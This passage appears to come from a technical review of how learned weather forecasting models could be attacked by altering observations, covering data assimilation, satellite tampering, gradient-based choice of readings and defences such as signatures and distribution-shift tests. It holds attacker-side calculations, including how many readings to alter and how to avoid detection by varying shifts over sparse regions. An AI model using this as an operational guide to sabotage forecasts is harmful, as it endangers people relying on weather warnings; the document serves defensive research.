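The list $K^Tg$ shows how strongly each reading affects the false storm, so the attacker can work directly with the patterns that the readings can produce. Forecasting centres already use the same mathematics to find which observations most improve their forecasts. An outsider would have difficulty working out $K$, because it depends on that day's background errors and on every other observation the centre accepts.

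### Patterns that assimilation weakens

Observations change the analysis only through $B$, the matrix of expected background errors. A forecast that misses warm air usually misses it over hundreds of kilometres, so the expected errors in $B$ are similar at neighbouring points. If one altered thermometer reads warm and its neighbour reads cold, most of the contrast is therefore treated as instrument error.

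Take two neighbouring grid points with a thermometer at each. All expected errors are 1 K, the instruments' errors are independent, and the two background errors have a correlation of 0.9. The formula gives a pattern of readings the weight

$$w = \frac{\lambda}{\lambda + \sigma_o^2}$$

where $\lambda$ is the variance of background errors in that pattern. It is 1 + 0.9, or 1.9 K², when both points are wrong in the same direction and 1 − 0.9, or 0.1 K², when they are wrong in opposite directions. The weights are 66% and 9%.

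The attacker has to raise both readings by 0.06 K to warm the analysis by 0.04 K at both points. To warm one point by 0.04 K and cool the other by the same amount, they have to move each reading 0.44 K, in opposite directions, or 4 K if the points are closer together and the correlation is 0.99.

Data assimilation would probably weaken FABLE greatly, because FABLE hides much of its alteration in small fluctuations between neighbouring grid points. The GenCast attack limits only the mean and standard deviation of the changes to each variable, so it does not favour smooth patterns either.

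$B$ also links variables. Wind and pressure errors in a forecast tend to occur together, so assimilation weakens a change in wind that has no matching change in pressure. Imgrund and colleagues did not require the changes in the GenCast attack to follow such relations, so assimilation would probably weaken some of those changes.

Some centres estimate background errors from a set of forecasts. *Comparing an Ensemble Kalman Filter to a 4DVAR Data Assimilation System* (2026) explains that weather services lack the computing power for the full method and use simplified versions, which represent the errors with a limited number of patterns. A set of 80 forecasts gives at most 79 independent patterns. Centres usually let these combine differently from region to region, which gives an attacker more ways to make changes that survive assimilation.

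Errors that grow quickly in a forecast make up much of the background error, so a good estimate of $B$ gives them a large variance. A harmful perturbation that resembles the early stage of a real storm would therefore keep more of its strength through assimilation than one that resembles noise.

### One altered reading among a hundred

Assimilation also dilutes smooth patterns. If 100 observations and a background all estimate the same temperature with independent errors of 1 K, the analysis is the average of the 101 estimates, so each observation has a weight of 1/101.

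The GenCast attack produced false extremes of wind and temperature by adding noise of about 4% of the background error, which here is 0.04 K. An attacker would have to shift a single observation by 4 K to move the analysis that far. That shift is 2.9 standard deviations of a normal departure, which is within ECMWF's usual limit of five. An attacker who controlled ten observations would need to shift each by only 0.4 K.

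| Change wanted in the analysis | One reading altered | Ten altered | Fifty altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 K, enough for false wind and temperature extremes in GenCast | 4.0 K | 0.4 K | 0.08 K |
| 0.07 K, the largest GenCast perturbation | 7.1 K | 0.7 K | 0.14 K |
| 0.4 K, if an attacker packs the 0.04 K perturbation into 1% of the grid | 40 K | 4.0 K | 0.8 K |

The table assumes that the centre accepts every reading in full. Under the Huber norm with a transition point of 1.5, or under ECMWF's rule for two-metre temperatures, one reading can move this analysis by at most about 0.015 K, however wrong it is. The attacker would need at least three readings to reach 0.04 K.

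The example leaves out several factors. Each ECMWF forecast uses millions of observations (Snell, 2026, *Behind every forecast*), but they are spread very unevenly. A lone buoy with the same accuracy as the background has a weight of one half, so shifting its reading by 0.08 K would be enough. Thinning might remove nine of the attacker's ten readings. Satellite errors are often correlated, and centres commonly compensate by assuming larger errors, which lowers the weight of each reading.

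Most importantly, the example covers only one temperature. The GenCast perturbation covers every variable at every height across the globe, at two times 12 hours apart, and an attacker would have to reproduce enough of it to noticeably change the forecast.

### Is one satellite enough?

Imgrund and colleagues argue that controlling a single satellite would be enough, because satellites supply about 90% of the data that centres assimilate and one in polar orbit scans the whole Earth in about 12 hours. They suggest that an attacker could sabotage a satellite from inside the organisation that runs it, tamper with its transmissions, break into a ground station or exploit a flaw in the satellite itself. A state could also alter the data from its own satellites.

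They base their noise limit on one satellite's average share of the observation error. They use the same share of the background error as a cautious substitute, because background errors are typically smaller than observation errors.

This argument limits the amount of noise but not its shape. A temperature sounder measures radiation from layers of air several kilometres deep. If the attacker wants a pattern that is warmer at one height and colder just above, the two changes nearly cancel in the measured radiation, so altering the readings cannot create the pattern. Sounders do not measure wind directly, but assimilation infers wind changes from the radiances, through $B$ and the forecast model, so the attacker cannot choose temperature and wind separately.

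Much of the altered data would never reach the analysis, because ECMWF's screening removes most satellite radiance reports. But one attacker can use a satellite to introduce coordinated errors into thousands of readings while keeping each well within its normal scatter, which puts them in a much better position than someone tampering with a thermometer.

Imgrund and colleagues acknowledge that they altered the assimilated grid, while a real attacker controls only the observations. Security researchers call this a feature-space attack, which changes the numbers a model receives, as opposed to a problem-space attack, which changes something the attacker can reach. Imgrund and colleagues maintain that their attack is still practical because their noise limit is conservative and their statistical test is stronger than ordinary quality control. Both points concern the size of the perturbation,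 so they don't establish whether any set of altered readings could produce its shape.

They also expect the gap to close as end-to-end systems arrive, because an attacker could then calculate gradients for individual observations. ECMWF is already bringing its experimental AI-DOP into real time, according to its *From observations to forecasts* (2026).

No published study appears to have passed deliberately altered observations through a working assimilation system, conventional or learned, and then run a learned model on the result. The closest real case was an accident. In ECMWF's test of December 1999, readings from a single Antarctic station created a false low-pressure area in the analysis, but they were wrong by 18 hPa and the station was in one of the sparsest parts of the observing network.

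### What the attacker must know and keep doing

Getting the forecast model's weights may be the easier part of an attack. Mahendran and colleagues consider model theft largely irrelevant at ECMWF, because ECMWF regularly publishes its models. Imgrund and colleagues think that if a centre kept its weights secret, an attacker who works by trying out inputs would probably need a universal perturbation, one that works on many different dates. They expect copying the model from its forecasts to be slow, because the attacker can't choose the inputs.

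The assimilation system is harder to copy. ECMWF publishes its methods and rejection limits, but an outsider would have to estimate the day's background errors and which observations the centre will accept. A national weather service could make both estimates by running its own assimilation.

The attacker would also have to keep altering readings for each new forecast. How far earlier changes would help, as Imgrund and colleagues suggest they might, depends on how heavily the centre weights the background. If $w_b$ is the background's weight and a perturbation grows by a factor $G$ between analyses, the next analysis keeps a fraction $a = Gw_b$ of it. An attacker who adds the same amount at every analysis builds up, at most,

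$$\frac{1}{1-a}$$

times that amount, provided $a$ is less than one.

With 100 good observations, $w_b$ is 1/101, and without growth the total is 1% larger than a single addition. With one observation for each background value, $w_b$ is 1/2 and the total is twice a single addition. If the pattern also grows by a factor of 1.4 every six hours, or fourfold per day, the total reaches 3.4 times a single addition. Spreading small changes over several days therefore works best over poorly observed oceans and with patterns that grow quickly.

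Repeating the attack also gives the centre more evidence of it. In the example with ten altered readings, the average of ten unaltered stations would typically differ from that of the other 90 by 0.33 K, so a shift of 0.4 K is unremarkable in one analysis. Averaged over nine analyses with independent errors, the typical difference falls to 0.11 K, and a constant 0.4 K shift stands out. The attacker can avoid this by varying the shift, which a moving weather pattern would require anyway.

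Even if the false storm appeared in every forecast, forecasters and their software would still process the output. Imgrund and colleagues doubt that statistical post-processing would remove it, because the corrections start from the corrupted forecast. Their doubt seems justified for a forecast two days ahead, since corrections towards current station readings lose most of their value within hours.

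### Are physics-based models safe because attacks cost too much?

All the difficulties with observations apply equally to a physics-based model that starts from the same analysis. In a white paper written at the IT company Eviden under an ECMWF contract, Mahendran and colleagues add that the extreme cost and time of finding an adversarial perturbation make attacks on physics-based models unfeasible. They give no calculation, and earlier in the paper they call adjoint models a mainstay of weather modelling.

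Centres that run 4D-Var use an adjoint for every analysis. The adjoint calculates how the misfit to the observations changes with the starting state, and the search uses that gradient to reduce the misfit. An attacker would replace the misfit with a score for the false storm. ECMWF has also long started its ensemble using singular vectors calculated over 48 hours, the same lead time as the main GenCast experiments.

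Researchers have even used scores much like the attacker's. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) describes work from 2012 that studied how tropical cyclones form and intensify, using an adjoint to find which changes to the starting conditions most affect the wind's kinetic energy in a chosen region. The GenCast attack's score for false wind was similar, since it depended on the forecast wind speed at a chosen place. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* also shows sensitivities for winds over the Bay of Biscay from a physics-based adjoint alongside those from SFNO, a learned model.

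By a rough calculation, a large forecasting centre has enough computing power for such an attack. Suppose an adjoint run takes three times as much computing as the forecast itself, and the attacker repeats a two-day forecast and its adjoint 50 times, the number of rounds in the GenCast attack. The attack then takes as much computing as a 400-day forecast (50 × 2 × 4). An ensemble of 51 forecasts for 15 days, like ECMWF's, takes as much as a 765-day forecast on the same grid.

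Time is a bigger problem, because the rounds have to run one after another, while ensemble members can run side by side. On a computer that covers ten forecast days in an hour, the 50 rounds would take 40 hours, which is too long for a storm two days away. Doubling the grid spacing cuts the time about eightfold, to five hours, and doubling the spacing again cuts it to less than one hour. Centres calculate singular vectors on coarse grids for the same reason.

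Learned models are still far easier to attack. Vonich and Hakim could calculate gradients over as many as 32 days with a small version of GraphCast, while the adjoints of physics-based models are reliable only for short forecasts. But the resources needed to attack physics-based models protect them mainly against individuals and small groups, and much less against a state with its own weather service. Mahendran and colleagues have a state attacker in mind when they discuss tampering with satellites.

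It is less clear how a physics-based model would respond to the perturbation. The GenCast attack turned changes of a few hundredths of a degree into a rise of more than 20 °C, and nobody has shown that the equations of motion allow such growth. A linear adjoint would also become inaccurate as the false storm developed, although recalculating the gradient in each round would help.

An attacker could save computation by calculating the perturbation on a learned model and adding it to the input of a physics-based one. The perturbation might lose some of its effect, though. The starting states that Vonich and Hakim adjusted to suit GraphCast helped Pangu-Weather much less, and a physics-based model differs from GraphCast even more than Pangu-Weather does.

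*Error Growth Dynamic and Predictability of Tropical Cyclone* (2026) describes an experiment that uses FuXi, a learned forecast model, to calculate which starting error within a fixed size limit grows most over the forecast. Unlike a singular vector calculation, this one accounts for the model's full nonlinear response. The experiment then adds the error to the starting state of WRF, a widely used physics-based model, and compares its growth and structure in the two models.

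The hypothesis is that the error will develop in much the same way in WRF as in FuXi. If it does, an attacker could use a fast learned model to find perturbations that also work on a physics-based one, without needing an adjoint. Such perturbations would also be more likely to survive data assimilation, because they would resemble the fast-growing errors that $B$ already allows for. However, the experiment concerns natural error growth in cyclones, and an attacker would still have to steer that growth towards a chosen false forecast.

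## Do models that forecast directly from observations lose the screening?

Without conventional assimilation, an end-to-end model has to rely on checks made before the data reach the network, a background if the system keeps one, or what the network learned in training to protect it against a bad reading.

### The systems and their skill

FengWu-Adas, FuXi Weather and Huracan keep a background. Chen, Bai and colleagues joined a learned assimilation network, Adas, to an existing learned forecast model, FengWu (*Towards an End-to-End Artificial Intelligence Driven Global Weather Forecasting System*, 2023). FengWu's six-hour forecast is the background, which Adas corrects with new readings. The assimilation network in Microsoft's Huracan takes in two of its own earlier states, six hours apart, and the observations from the six hours before each state (Ni, Weyn and colleagues, *Huracan*, 2025).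 A second network makes the forecast.

Aardvark and ECMWF's direct observation prediction have no background. *Data Driven Weather Forecasts Trained and Initialised Directly from Observations* (McNally, Lessig and colleagues, 2024) describes ECMWF's first prototype, which took 12 hours of observations and predicted those of the next 12 hours. It learned to predict station readings but took in only satellite data, so a heated thermometer could not have affected its forecasts.

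ObsCast, also from Microsoft, has no background either. It forecasts near-surface weather over the contiguous United States and Europe for up to 18 hours, on a grid of about 5 km. Zhao, Xiang and colleagues (2026) trained it without a reanalysis or any other product of a physics-based model, as described in *Skillful high-resolution weather forecasting independent of physical models*. One network learns from station readings to fill in a complete map, and a second learns to forecast those maps from observations.

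In the table, HRES is ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based forecast, GFS is NOAA's global one, and HRRR is NOAA's 3 km model for the United States.

| System | Observations | Skill against physics-based forecasts | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| FengWu-Adas | Balloons, aircraft, land stations, ships, buoys | Worse than HRES for the first week, better from about day 7 or 8 | Research system, tested on 2017 |
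| FuXi Weather | Mainly satellites | Had not matched the best systems by 2025, according to Ni and colleagues | Journal paper in 2025; a successor, FuXiWeather2, in 2026 |
| Huracan | Satellites, radio occultation, balloons, land stations | As good as or better than ECMWF's ensemble in 80.2% of 697 comparisons | Research system, tested on 2024 |
| Aardvark | Satellites, balloons, land stations, ships, buoys | Better than GFS for two-metre temperature and sea-level pressure; worse than GFS and HRES up to day 8 for the pressure pattern 5 km up | Journal paper in 2025 |
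| ECMWF's direct observation prediction | Satellites, in the 2024 prototype | No comparison for the prototype; a later version, GraphDOP, was still behind in 2025 | Newest version, AIFS-DOP, in 2026 |
| ObsCast | Land stations, radar, satellites, balloons | Better than HRRR, HRES and GFS for most near-surface variables up to 18 hours | Research system, 2026 |

These scores are a weak guide to how the systems handle bad data. Huracan's 80.2% includes as matches any scores within 2% of ECMWF's. Ni and colleagues also compared each system's forecasts with its own analysis, so a bad reading that shifted both would hardly change the score. Zhao and colleagues ran a harder test by also checking ObsCast at about 800 American and 280 European stations that they had kept out of training. ObsCast lost its lead over HRRR for two-metre temperature after 14 hours.

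*WeatherNext 3* (2026), on another global model that uses raw observations, cites AIFS-DOP, so the approach now extends beyond the systems in the table.

### Checks that the data had already passed

In these papers, "raw" mostly means that the observations have not been converted into a gridded analysis. Most of the data had still gone through some form of quality control.

| System | Checks before the data reach the network | What the network receives about quality |
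|---|---|---|
| FengWu-Adas | NOAA's quality markers | A confidence between 0 and 1 for each value |
| Huracan | Removal of flagged data and of impossible satellite values | Viewing angle and time of satellite data, but no quality figure |
| Aardvark | Quality-controlled station archive; satellite records adjusted to be consistent over time | A measure of how much data there is nearby |
| ECMWF's 2024 prototype | None described | Place and time of each observation |
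| ObsCast | Standard checks that remove suspect station reports | None described |

FengWu-Adas relies most openly on a conventional centre. Its observations come from files that NOAA prepares for its own assimilation system, with a quality marker on each value. Chen and colleagues turn the marker, the time difference and the distance to the grid point into a confidence $m$. In simplified form, Adas then updates the background $x_b$ with the observations $y$ as follows:

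$$x_{\text{new}} = \text{Attention}(m\,x_b,\;y) + (1-m)\,x_b$$

The network uses learned attention to combine the background and the observations. Where $m$ is 0, the background mostly passes through unchanged, and where $m$ is 1, the observations have their full effect. This is close to giving each observation an explicit error estimate, but the network does not work out the starting confidence, so a wrong value that NOAA has marked as good starts with high confidence. In live use, the system would need NOAA's markers or a substitute.

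Huracan's own checks are much looser. Ni and colleagues remove data with bad quality flags and any brightness temperature (the temperature that corresponds to the measured radiation) below 100 K or above 400 K. A channel that should read 250 K could therefore be off by almost 150 K in either direction and still pass, unless the satellite operator had flagged it.

Huracan also averages all the station readings nearest to each point of its one-degree grid before the network receives them. Suppose ten stations share a grid point, and one reads 30 K too cold but isn't flagged as bad. The average is 3 K too cold, and the network can't detect that one station differs from the other nine. A conventional background check would reject the faulty reading and keep the other nine.

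The producers of Aardvark's data archives did much of the screening and correction. Its land-station data come from HadISD, a quality-controlled archive. For satellites, Vaughan and colleagues used, where they could, climate data records whose producers had adjusted data from older sensors to match current ones. This removes some of the bias that variational bias correction would otherwise handle, but the producers had to make the adjustments in advance, with years of data to compare.

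Archive compilers can also check a reading against what the same station and its neighbours reported afterwards, whereas a live system has only past and present reports. Vaughan and colleagues required their data sources to be available in near real time, but they tested Aardvark on archived data for 2018. If the live data contain more errors than the archive, the test overstates how well the system would perform in live use.

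ObsCast takes station data from WeatherReal, which combines hundreds of public and private networks and removes suspect reports with standard algorithms. A service that ran ObsCast could keep these checks, because they don't require a physics-based forecast.

### Why screening might be lost

A system without a background forecast can't screen observations by how far they differ from one. *Error in ERA5 2m Temperature identified using GraphCast* (2026) describes how ERA5 rejects a two-metre temperature observation that differs from the background forecast by more than 7.5 °C. Aardvark has no background forecast, so it can't apply even this simple rule.

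In the earlier example, a reading 5 K too warm was 3.5 standard deviations from an equally accurate background and moved the analysis by 2.5 K. Suppose the same reading comes from a lone buoy, there is no background, and satellites alone can determine the temperature there to within 2 K. The reading is then only 2.2 standard deviations out, which makes the error harder to detect. The best weight for a sound buoy is 0.8, so the faulty reading moves the analysis by 4 K instead of 2.5 K.

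Keeping a background gives the network something to compare observations with, but doesn't guarantee that the network uses it to check them. Chen and colleagues started FengWu-Adas from a background of pure random noise, and it recovered within a few days, so it must be able to follow observations that disagree completely with the background. That is useful after a breakdown, but a background check is meant to favour the background when an observation is faulty. The noise test doesn't show whether Adas would recognise one bad reading against a good background.

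Most of these systems also lack an explicit assumed error for each observation. A conventional centre can double the assumed error of a doubtful instrument. A user of Aardvark can remove a station from the input but cannot halve its weight, because the weights are spread through the network's millions of parameters. FengWu-Adas is the exception, since its user could lower the confidence assigned to an observation.

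The third loss is adaptive bias correction. Suppose a satellite channel reads 0.5 K too warm throughout the training period, and the network learns to compensate. If the sensor later drifts by another 0.5 K, the network still corrects only for the original bias, which leaves every reading from that sensor 0.5 K off. Variational bias correction would adjust its coefficients as new data arrived, but a network with fixed weights must be retrained.

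Huracan might have particular trouble when a sensor drifts on only one satellite. It merges channels with similar frequencies from different instruments, and its inputs include the viewing angle and time for each type of instrument but not the identity of the satellite. The network therefore has no direct way to weight the drifting sensor differently from an accurate one of the same type on another satellite. ObsCast is slightly less exposed to this problem because it keeps microwave data from NOAA's satellites separate from data from Europe's Metop satellites.

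### How a network could learn to screen

The opposing argument is that a network trained on imperfect data can learn some of the effect of quality control without explicit rules. Aardvark, Huracan and FengWu-Adas learn to reproduce ERA5. If ERA5's quality control rejected a faulty reading, the ERA5 field doesn't follow that reading, and training penalises the network for following it.

With squared error as the training penalty, the best possible output is the average true value over all cases with the same inputs. In the earlier example of one thermometer and a background, both with expected errors of 1 K, a reading at a distance $d$ from the background should move the analysis by

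$$P(\text{sound}\mid d)\times\frac{d}{2}$$

where $P(\text{sound}\mid d)$ is the probability that a reading with that departure has no gross error. The ideal network learns this curve from examples. The table gives the curve for three training sets, with gross errors again equally likely to put a reading anywhere within 10 K of the background.

| Distance from the background | No gross errors in training | 1 in 1,000 readings | 1 in 100 readings |
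|---|---|---|---|
| 2 K | 1.0 K | 1.0 K | 1.0 K |
| 5 K | 2.5 K | 2.3 K | 1.3 K |
| 8 K | 4.0 K | 0.0 K | 0.0 K |

Even a few gross errors in the training data can teach the network to ignore the most extreme readings. But suppose an archive has removed nine out of ten gross errors, so that 1 in 1,000 readings is faulty in training and 1 in 100 in live use. The network then moves the analysis by 2.3 K for a 5 K departure, when 1.3 K would be best. Without gross errors, the training data would contain a departure of 8 K or more only about once in 65 million readings. The 4.0 K in the table assumes that the network extends the straight line it learned from smaller departures, but nothing in its training ensures this.

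*FuXiWeather2* (2026) gives a real example of how training data determine the weight a network gives each instrument. Its developers used simulated observations to fill gaps in the historical record of radio occultation and two kinds of microwave sounder. When they later withheld each data type in turn, these instruments appeared disproportionately important. The developers attribute this to the simulated data, which were idealised and did not adequately account for real observation errors. A network trained on overly clean data will probably give the real instrument too much weight.

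ECMWF's prototype and ObsCast never use ERA5, so they can't learn screening from it. They learn by predicting observations from other observations. To train ObsCast, Zhao and colleagues hid each station's reading and made the network reconstruct it from its surroundings, with some neighbouring stations removed at random. This resembles TITAN's spatial consistency test, which estimates a station's temperature without using its reading. A centre could check incoming reports against ObsCast's reconstructions, but Zhao and colleagues don't describe doing this, and in operation ObsCast runs only its forecast network.

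Training a network to predict one observation from others rewards it for ignoring random errors, which it can't predict, but also for reproducing predictable ones. If most private stations stand too close to buildings and read 1 K too warm at night, a network that learns from them will forecast nights 1 K too warm and score well when tested at similar stations. ObsCast's held-out stations come from the same collection as its training stations, so they could not expose a bias that most of them share. Its quality control looks for suspect reports, and reports with such a common bias would not look suspect.

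These models also still benefit from redundant observations. ObsCast had temperature readings from about 23,000 American stations in 2024, so one silent or faulty station matters little. In ECMWF's prototype, the visible-light satellite images used as input contained sporadic calibration anomalies on the dark side of the Earth, yet the network predicted plausible clouds there for the next 12 hours. McNally and colleagues think it drew on infrared data. This is only one example, chosen to show something else, but it is consistent with a network that relies on its other instruments when one provides no useful data.

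### What the tests have covered

Most tests remove observations instead of corrupting them. *OMG-HD* (2024) tested a regional model for the United States with 5%, 15%, 30% or 50% of the station readings hidden at forecast time. The model still beat HRRR for all variables except temperature and wind speed at lead times of 1–2 and 9–12 hours. *HealDA* moved the 24-hour observation window three hours earlier, so that it ended at the analysis time, and a standard error score for ensemble forecasts rose by about 3% on average.

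*Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (2026) tests a model's estimate of its own uncertainty by withholding one type of observation. The test sets the internal representation of those observations to zero, which the model already treats as having no data. If the estimate works, the uncertainty from observations should rise while the uncertainty from the forecast model stays the same. A failed sensor that sends no data should trigger this response, but a sensor that sends wrong data might not, because the model would still treat its data as present.

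The difference between missing and wrong readings limits what any test with missing data can show about faulty observations. These models are designed to handle gaps, which occur in every training example because satellites cover only part of the globe at a time, but a wrong reading looks like a valid observation.

Chen and colleagues simulated observations from ERA5, added random noise in seven steps from 0 to 10%, and found that the analysis error rose by much less than the observation error. Sensitivity should fall further with more observations. But the noise was Gaussian, so it almost never produced gross errors. A Gaussian error exceeds five standard deviations about once in 1.7 million values, whereas the example above assumed gross errors in one reading out of a hundred. The test also gave every simulated observation full confidence, so it didn't show how well the confidence values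 protect the analysis from poor data.

*Domain-Adaptive Data Assimilation for Global AI Weather Forecasting* (Seo, Brenowitz and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing a deliberate alteration. Its method, DADA, adapts a background from another system to suit a learned forecast model. It adds a change to the background from six hours earlier, runs the forecast model forward, and uses gradients to adjust the change so that the result agrees better with the observations. The model's weights stay fixed.

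To test whether DADA follows its observations, Seo and colleagues took ERA5 temperatures about 5.5 km up at scattered points over the Tibetan Plateau and shifted them all by the same amount, between −5 K and +5 K. They used one date in March 2023, a background from NOAA and the learned model Aurora. The analysis moved in proportion to the shift, both at the chosen points and between them, while the typical change outside the region stayed below about 0.08 K. The effects weakened over the next ten days, but the warm and cold shifts still changed temperatures over the plateau in opposite directions.

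A system that screened observations would respond less and less as the shift became implausible. DADA's response did not level off in this way for shifts up to 5 K. However, the shifted values were all consistent with one another, so a conventional system might also have accepted them, as it accepts errors shared by several neighbouring stations.

The experiment combined altered observations, a learned assimilation step and a learned forecast, which are most of the parts of an attack test that researchers have yet to run. But its observations were synthetic, its designers wanted the analysis to follow them, and DADA depends on a background from a separate system. No published test appears to have given an end-to-end system realistic gross errors, such as a temperature with the wrong sign, a station at the wrong coordinates or a sensor that slowly drifts.

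### Gradients for individual observations

Neural networks provide gradients by construction, as Beucler and colleagues point out, so in an end-to-end model one backward pass runs from a forecast quantity $J$ to every observation $y_i$. For small changes,

$$\Delta J \approx \sum_i \frac{\partial J}{\partial y_i}\,\Delta y_i$$

If $J$ is the forecast wind over a city and its gradient with respect to one reading is 0.02 metres per second per kelvin, a 5 K error in that reading changes $J$ by about 0.1 metres per second.

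*Using data assimilation tools to dissect GraphDOP* (2025) applies this to GraphDOP, ECMWF's system. The researchers calculated the model's sensitivity to its inputs and found patterns that followed the movement of storms. They also adapted a diagnostic, used by forecasting centres for decades, that estimates how much each observation raised or lowered the forecast error. It can show whether the model relies too much or too little on one type of instrument, which partly makes up for the lack of explicit observation errors. Their version of GraphDOP used a limited set of observation types, and they averaged the results over two months in early 2023.

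They suggest using the diagnostic for quality control while the system runs, but it measures the effect on forecast error, which a centre can calculate only after the weather has happened. The diagnostic could help identify an instrument that has done harm for weeks, but a centre would need another measure to stop a bad reading before the forecast. Flagging readings with unusually large gradients would show where a mistake would matter most, but not whether there is one. Correct pressure readings near the centre of a fast-developing storm may also have a large influence.

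Someone who wants to alter a conventional analysis through observations has to estimate the weighting matrix $K$ for that day. In an end-to-end model, the equivalent of $K$ is inside the network, so an attacker with the weights and the day's observations can use the same gradients to calculate which readings to change and in which direction. Vaughan and colleagues planned to publish Aardvark's code and data after peer review, and many weather observations are openly available.

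With the example gradient, an attacker who shifted 100 readings by 5 K each in the most harmful direction could change the forecast wind by about 10 metres per second, if the forecast changed in proportion to the shifts. The change may be smaller, since a network that had learned to ignore outliers would respond less to large shifts. Aardvark has no background check that would reject a 5 K change, although a service could check observations before passing them to the model.

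### An experiment that would answer the question

The missing evidence is how an end-to-end model responds as a reading becomes more and more wrong. A researcher could measure this directly:

1. Collect reports from before quality control, together with a conventional centre's record of which ones it rejected.
2. Run the end-to-end model with and without the rejected reports. The difference in forecast error shows how much the model depends on screening by others.
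3. Take one sound reading, change it by amounts from 0 to 50 K, and record how far the model's estimate of the present atmosphere moves each time.
4. Repeat this for readings in dense and sparse regions, and for realistic faults: a wrong sign, a wrong position, a drift of 0.1 K a month, and a shared error in a dozen neighbouring stations.
5. Add correct readings that look wrong, such as the low pressures that ECMWF's old limits rejected during the storm Martin.

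ECMWF's prototype has no gridded analysis, so the third step would measure the change in its predicted observations instead. If the curve is a straight line, the network has learned no screening. If it levels off, the network limits the influence of outliers much as the Huber norm does, and if it returns to zero, the network has learned to reject them. The test must include the correct but surprising readings because a network could do well on all the faults by discounting anything unusual.

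Vaughan and colleagues report that Aardvark makes a full forecast in about one second on four graphics processors, so 10,000 forecasts from altered observations would take less than three hours. It would be harder to obtain unscreened reports and rejection records for a period outside the model's training data, and to run a conventional system on the same faulty reports for comparison.

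## Which defences are available, and how well do they work?

Until someone runs that experiment, weather services have to choose defences based on weaker evidence. They can apply these defences at the instruments, to incoming reports, inside the learned model, and to its forecasts.

### Protecting the source

The station at Charles de Gaulle had a one-metre fence and no camera. A higher fence and a camera would have discouraged tampering, but a second thermometer a few metres away would probably protect forecasts better. Software could compare the two readings within minutes, so an intruder would have to heat both thermometers by the same amount to avoid detection.

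In *The risk of weather data sabotage is rising* (MIT Technology Review, July 2026), Monique Kuglitsch, Jesper Dramsch and two colleagues call for continuous monitoring of stations and point out that people noticed the Paris spikes by chance. The motive for sabotage is likely to last because betting on the weather is an old and widespread habit that phones have made easy (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

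Weather services can guard the instruments at airport stations, but not those on drifting buoys or private balconies. Guarding instruments also doesn't help when a state alters the data from its own satellites.

Digital signatures protect a report on its way to the forecasting centre. The sender calculates a signature from the report and a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. If someone changes 14.0 °C to 19.0 °C in transit, the check fails. But the check can't detect a wrong reading from a heated thermometer, because the station signs that reading like any other.

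The World Meteorological Organization is moving its international data exchange to WIS 2.0, a system in which weather services publish data online and send notifications that can include a checksum. A checksum reveals whether a file was damaged in transit. Unlike a signature, it needs no secret key, so an intruder who can replace both the file and the notification can calculate a matching checksum.

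Authentication can also protect navigation signals. Europe's Galileo system does this with Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA). A satellite broadcasts its navigation message with a short code calculated from a secret key, then releases the key some seconds later so that receivers can check the code. A spoofer can't calculate the code before the key is released, and receivers don't accept codes made with that key afterwards.

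A radiosonde that checked these codes could discard forged messages and report no position instead of a false one. Data assimilation can handle a missing value much more easily than a wrong one. But OSNMA does not protect against jamming, and a spoofer who records genuine signals and rebroadcasts them with a delay can still shift the calculated position. None of the balloon and aircraft studies described earlier tested OSNMA.

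The analysis file needs protection too. Mahendran and colleagues describe ECMWF's layered approach, which divides the data-centre network into security zones so that staff can control and monitor traffic between them. A signature on the file, checked just before the forecast model reads it, would reveal an edit made after signing.

### Watching what arrives

Many small errors that are consistent with one another can pass a check that examines each reading separately. A test for distribution shift instead compares a whole batch of readings with the usual distribution. Mahendran and colleagues suggest using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test and the Wasserstein distance.

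Suppose ten thermometers out of a hundred read 0.4 K too warm, and departures from the background normally have a standard deviation of 1.4 K. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the share of departures below each value in the new batch with the usual share, and takes the largest gap. A 0.4 K shift produces a gap of about 0.11. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the gap must exceed $1.36/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ independent readings, so the test needs about 150 readings from the ten stations, or 15 hours of hourly reports.

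If the centre tests all hundred stations together, the ninety sound ones shrink the gap to about 0.011, and the test needs roughly 14,600 readings, or six days. The Wasserstein distance, the average amount the values would have to move to match the usual distribution, also falls from 0.4 K to 0.04 K. The centre doesn't know in advance which ten stations to group. If it tries 1,000 groupings at a 5% false-alarm rate, it should expect about 50 false alarms.

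Machine learning can also be used to check individual instruments over time. *Integrated Novelty Detection Systems* (2026) tests automatic checks on rain gauges in Oklahoma and in Kenya, where the gauges belong to TAHMO, a network of African weather stations. TAHMO's existing check against satellite data runs once a quarter, so its delay is 90 days. The targets for the new checks are a 5% miss rate for faulty gauges, a false-alarm rate below 20%, and a delay of no more than 90 days. False alarms waste technicians' time by sending them to working stations.

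Whether a 20% false-alarm rate is acceptable depends on how the rate is defined. Suppose 50 of 1,000 gauges are faulty and the check finds 95% of them. If it wrongly flags 20% of the sound gauges, technicians make 190 wasted visits and about 48 useful ones. If instead 20% of the alarms are false, they make about 12 wasted visits. The faulty gauges in these tests were scattered at random, so the tests don't cover neighbouring gauges that share a fault.

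A detector that examines the whole gridded state needs a much lower false-alarm rate. At a centre that makes four analyses a day, a detector that wrongly flags 1% of clean states would raise about 15 false alarms a year. Isolation Forest, which flagged about half the clean inputs in the FABLE tests, would raise about 730.

Checking whether the atmospheric state obeys physical relations might catch attacks that Imgrund and colleagues could not detect statistically. But genuine measurements also break these relations slightly, because instruments have errors. The stricter a detector of unusual states is, the more often it will also flag real storms, because extreme weather is unusual by definition.

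### Training the model to resist

Adversarial training has made neural networks more robust in other fields. At each step, the software looks for the small input change that does the most harm, then adjusts the model's weights to reduce the error on the altered input:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

Here $\theta$ is the set of weights, $x$ is the starting state, $\delta$ is the change, of size at most $\epsilon$, and $L$ measures the error of the forecast $f_\theta$ against $y$, the weather that followed.

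The method assumes that $y$ is still the right answer after the input is altered. That is true of a stop sign with a sticker on it, but a slightly different starting state of the atmosphere can lead to different weather. Mahendran and colleagues raise this objection and conclude that developers should train on altered inputs only where the model reacts strongly and the atmosphere would not.

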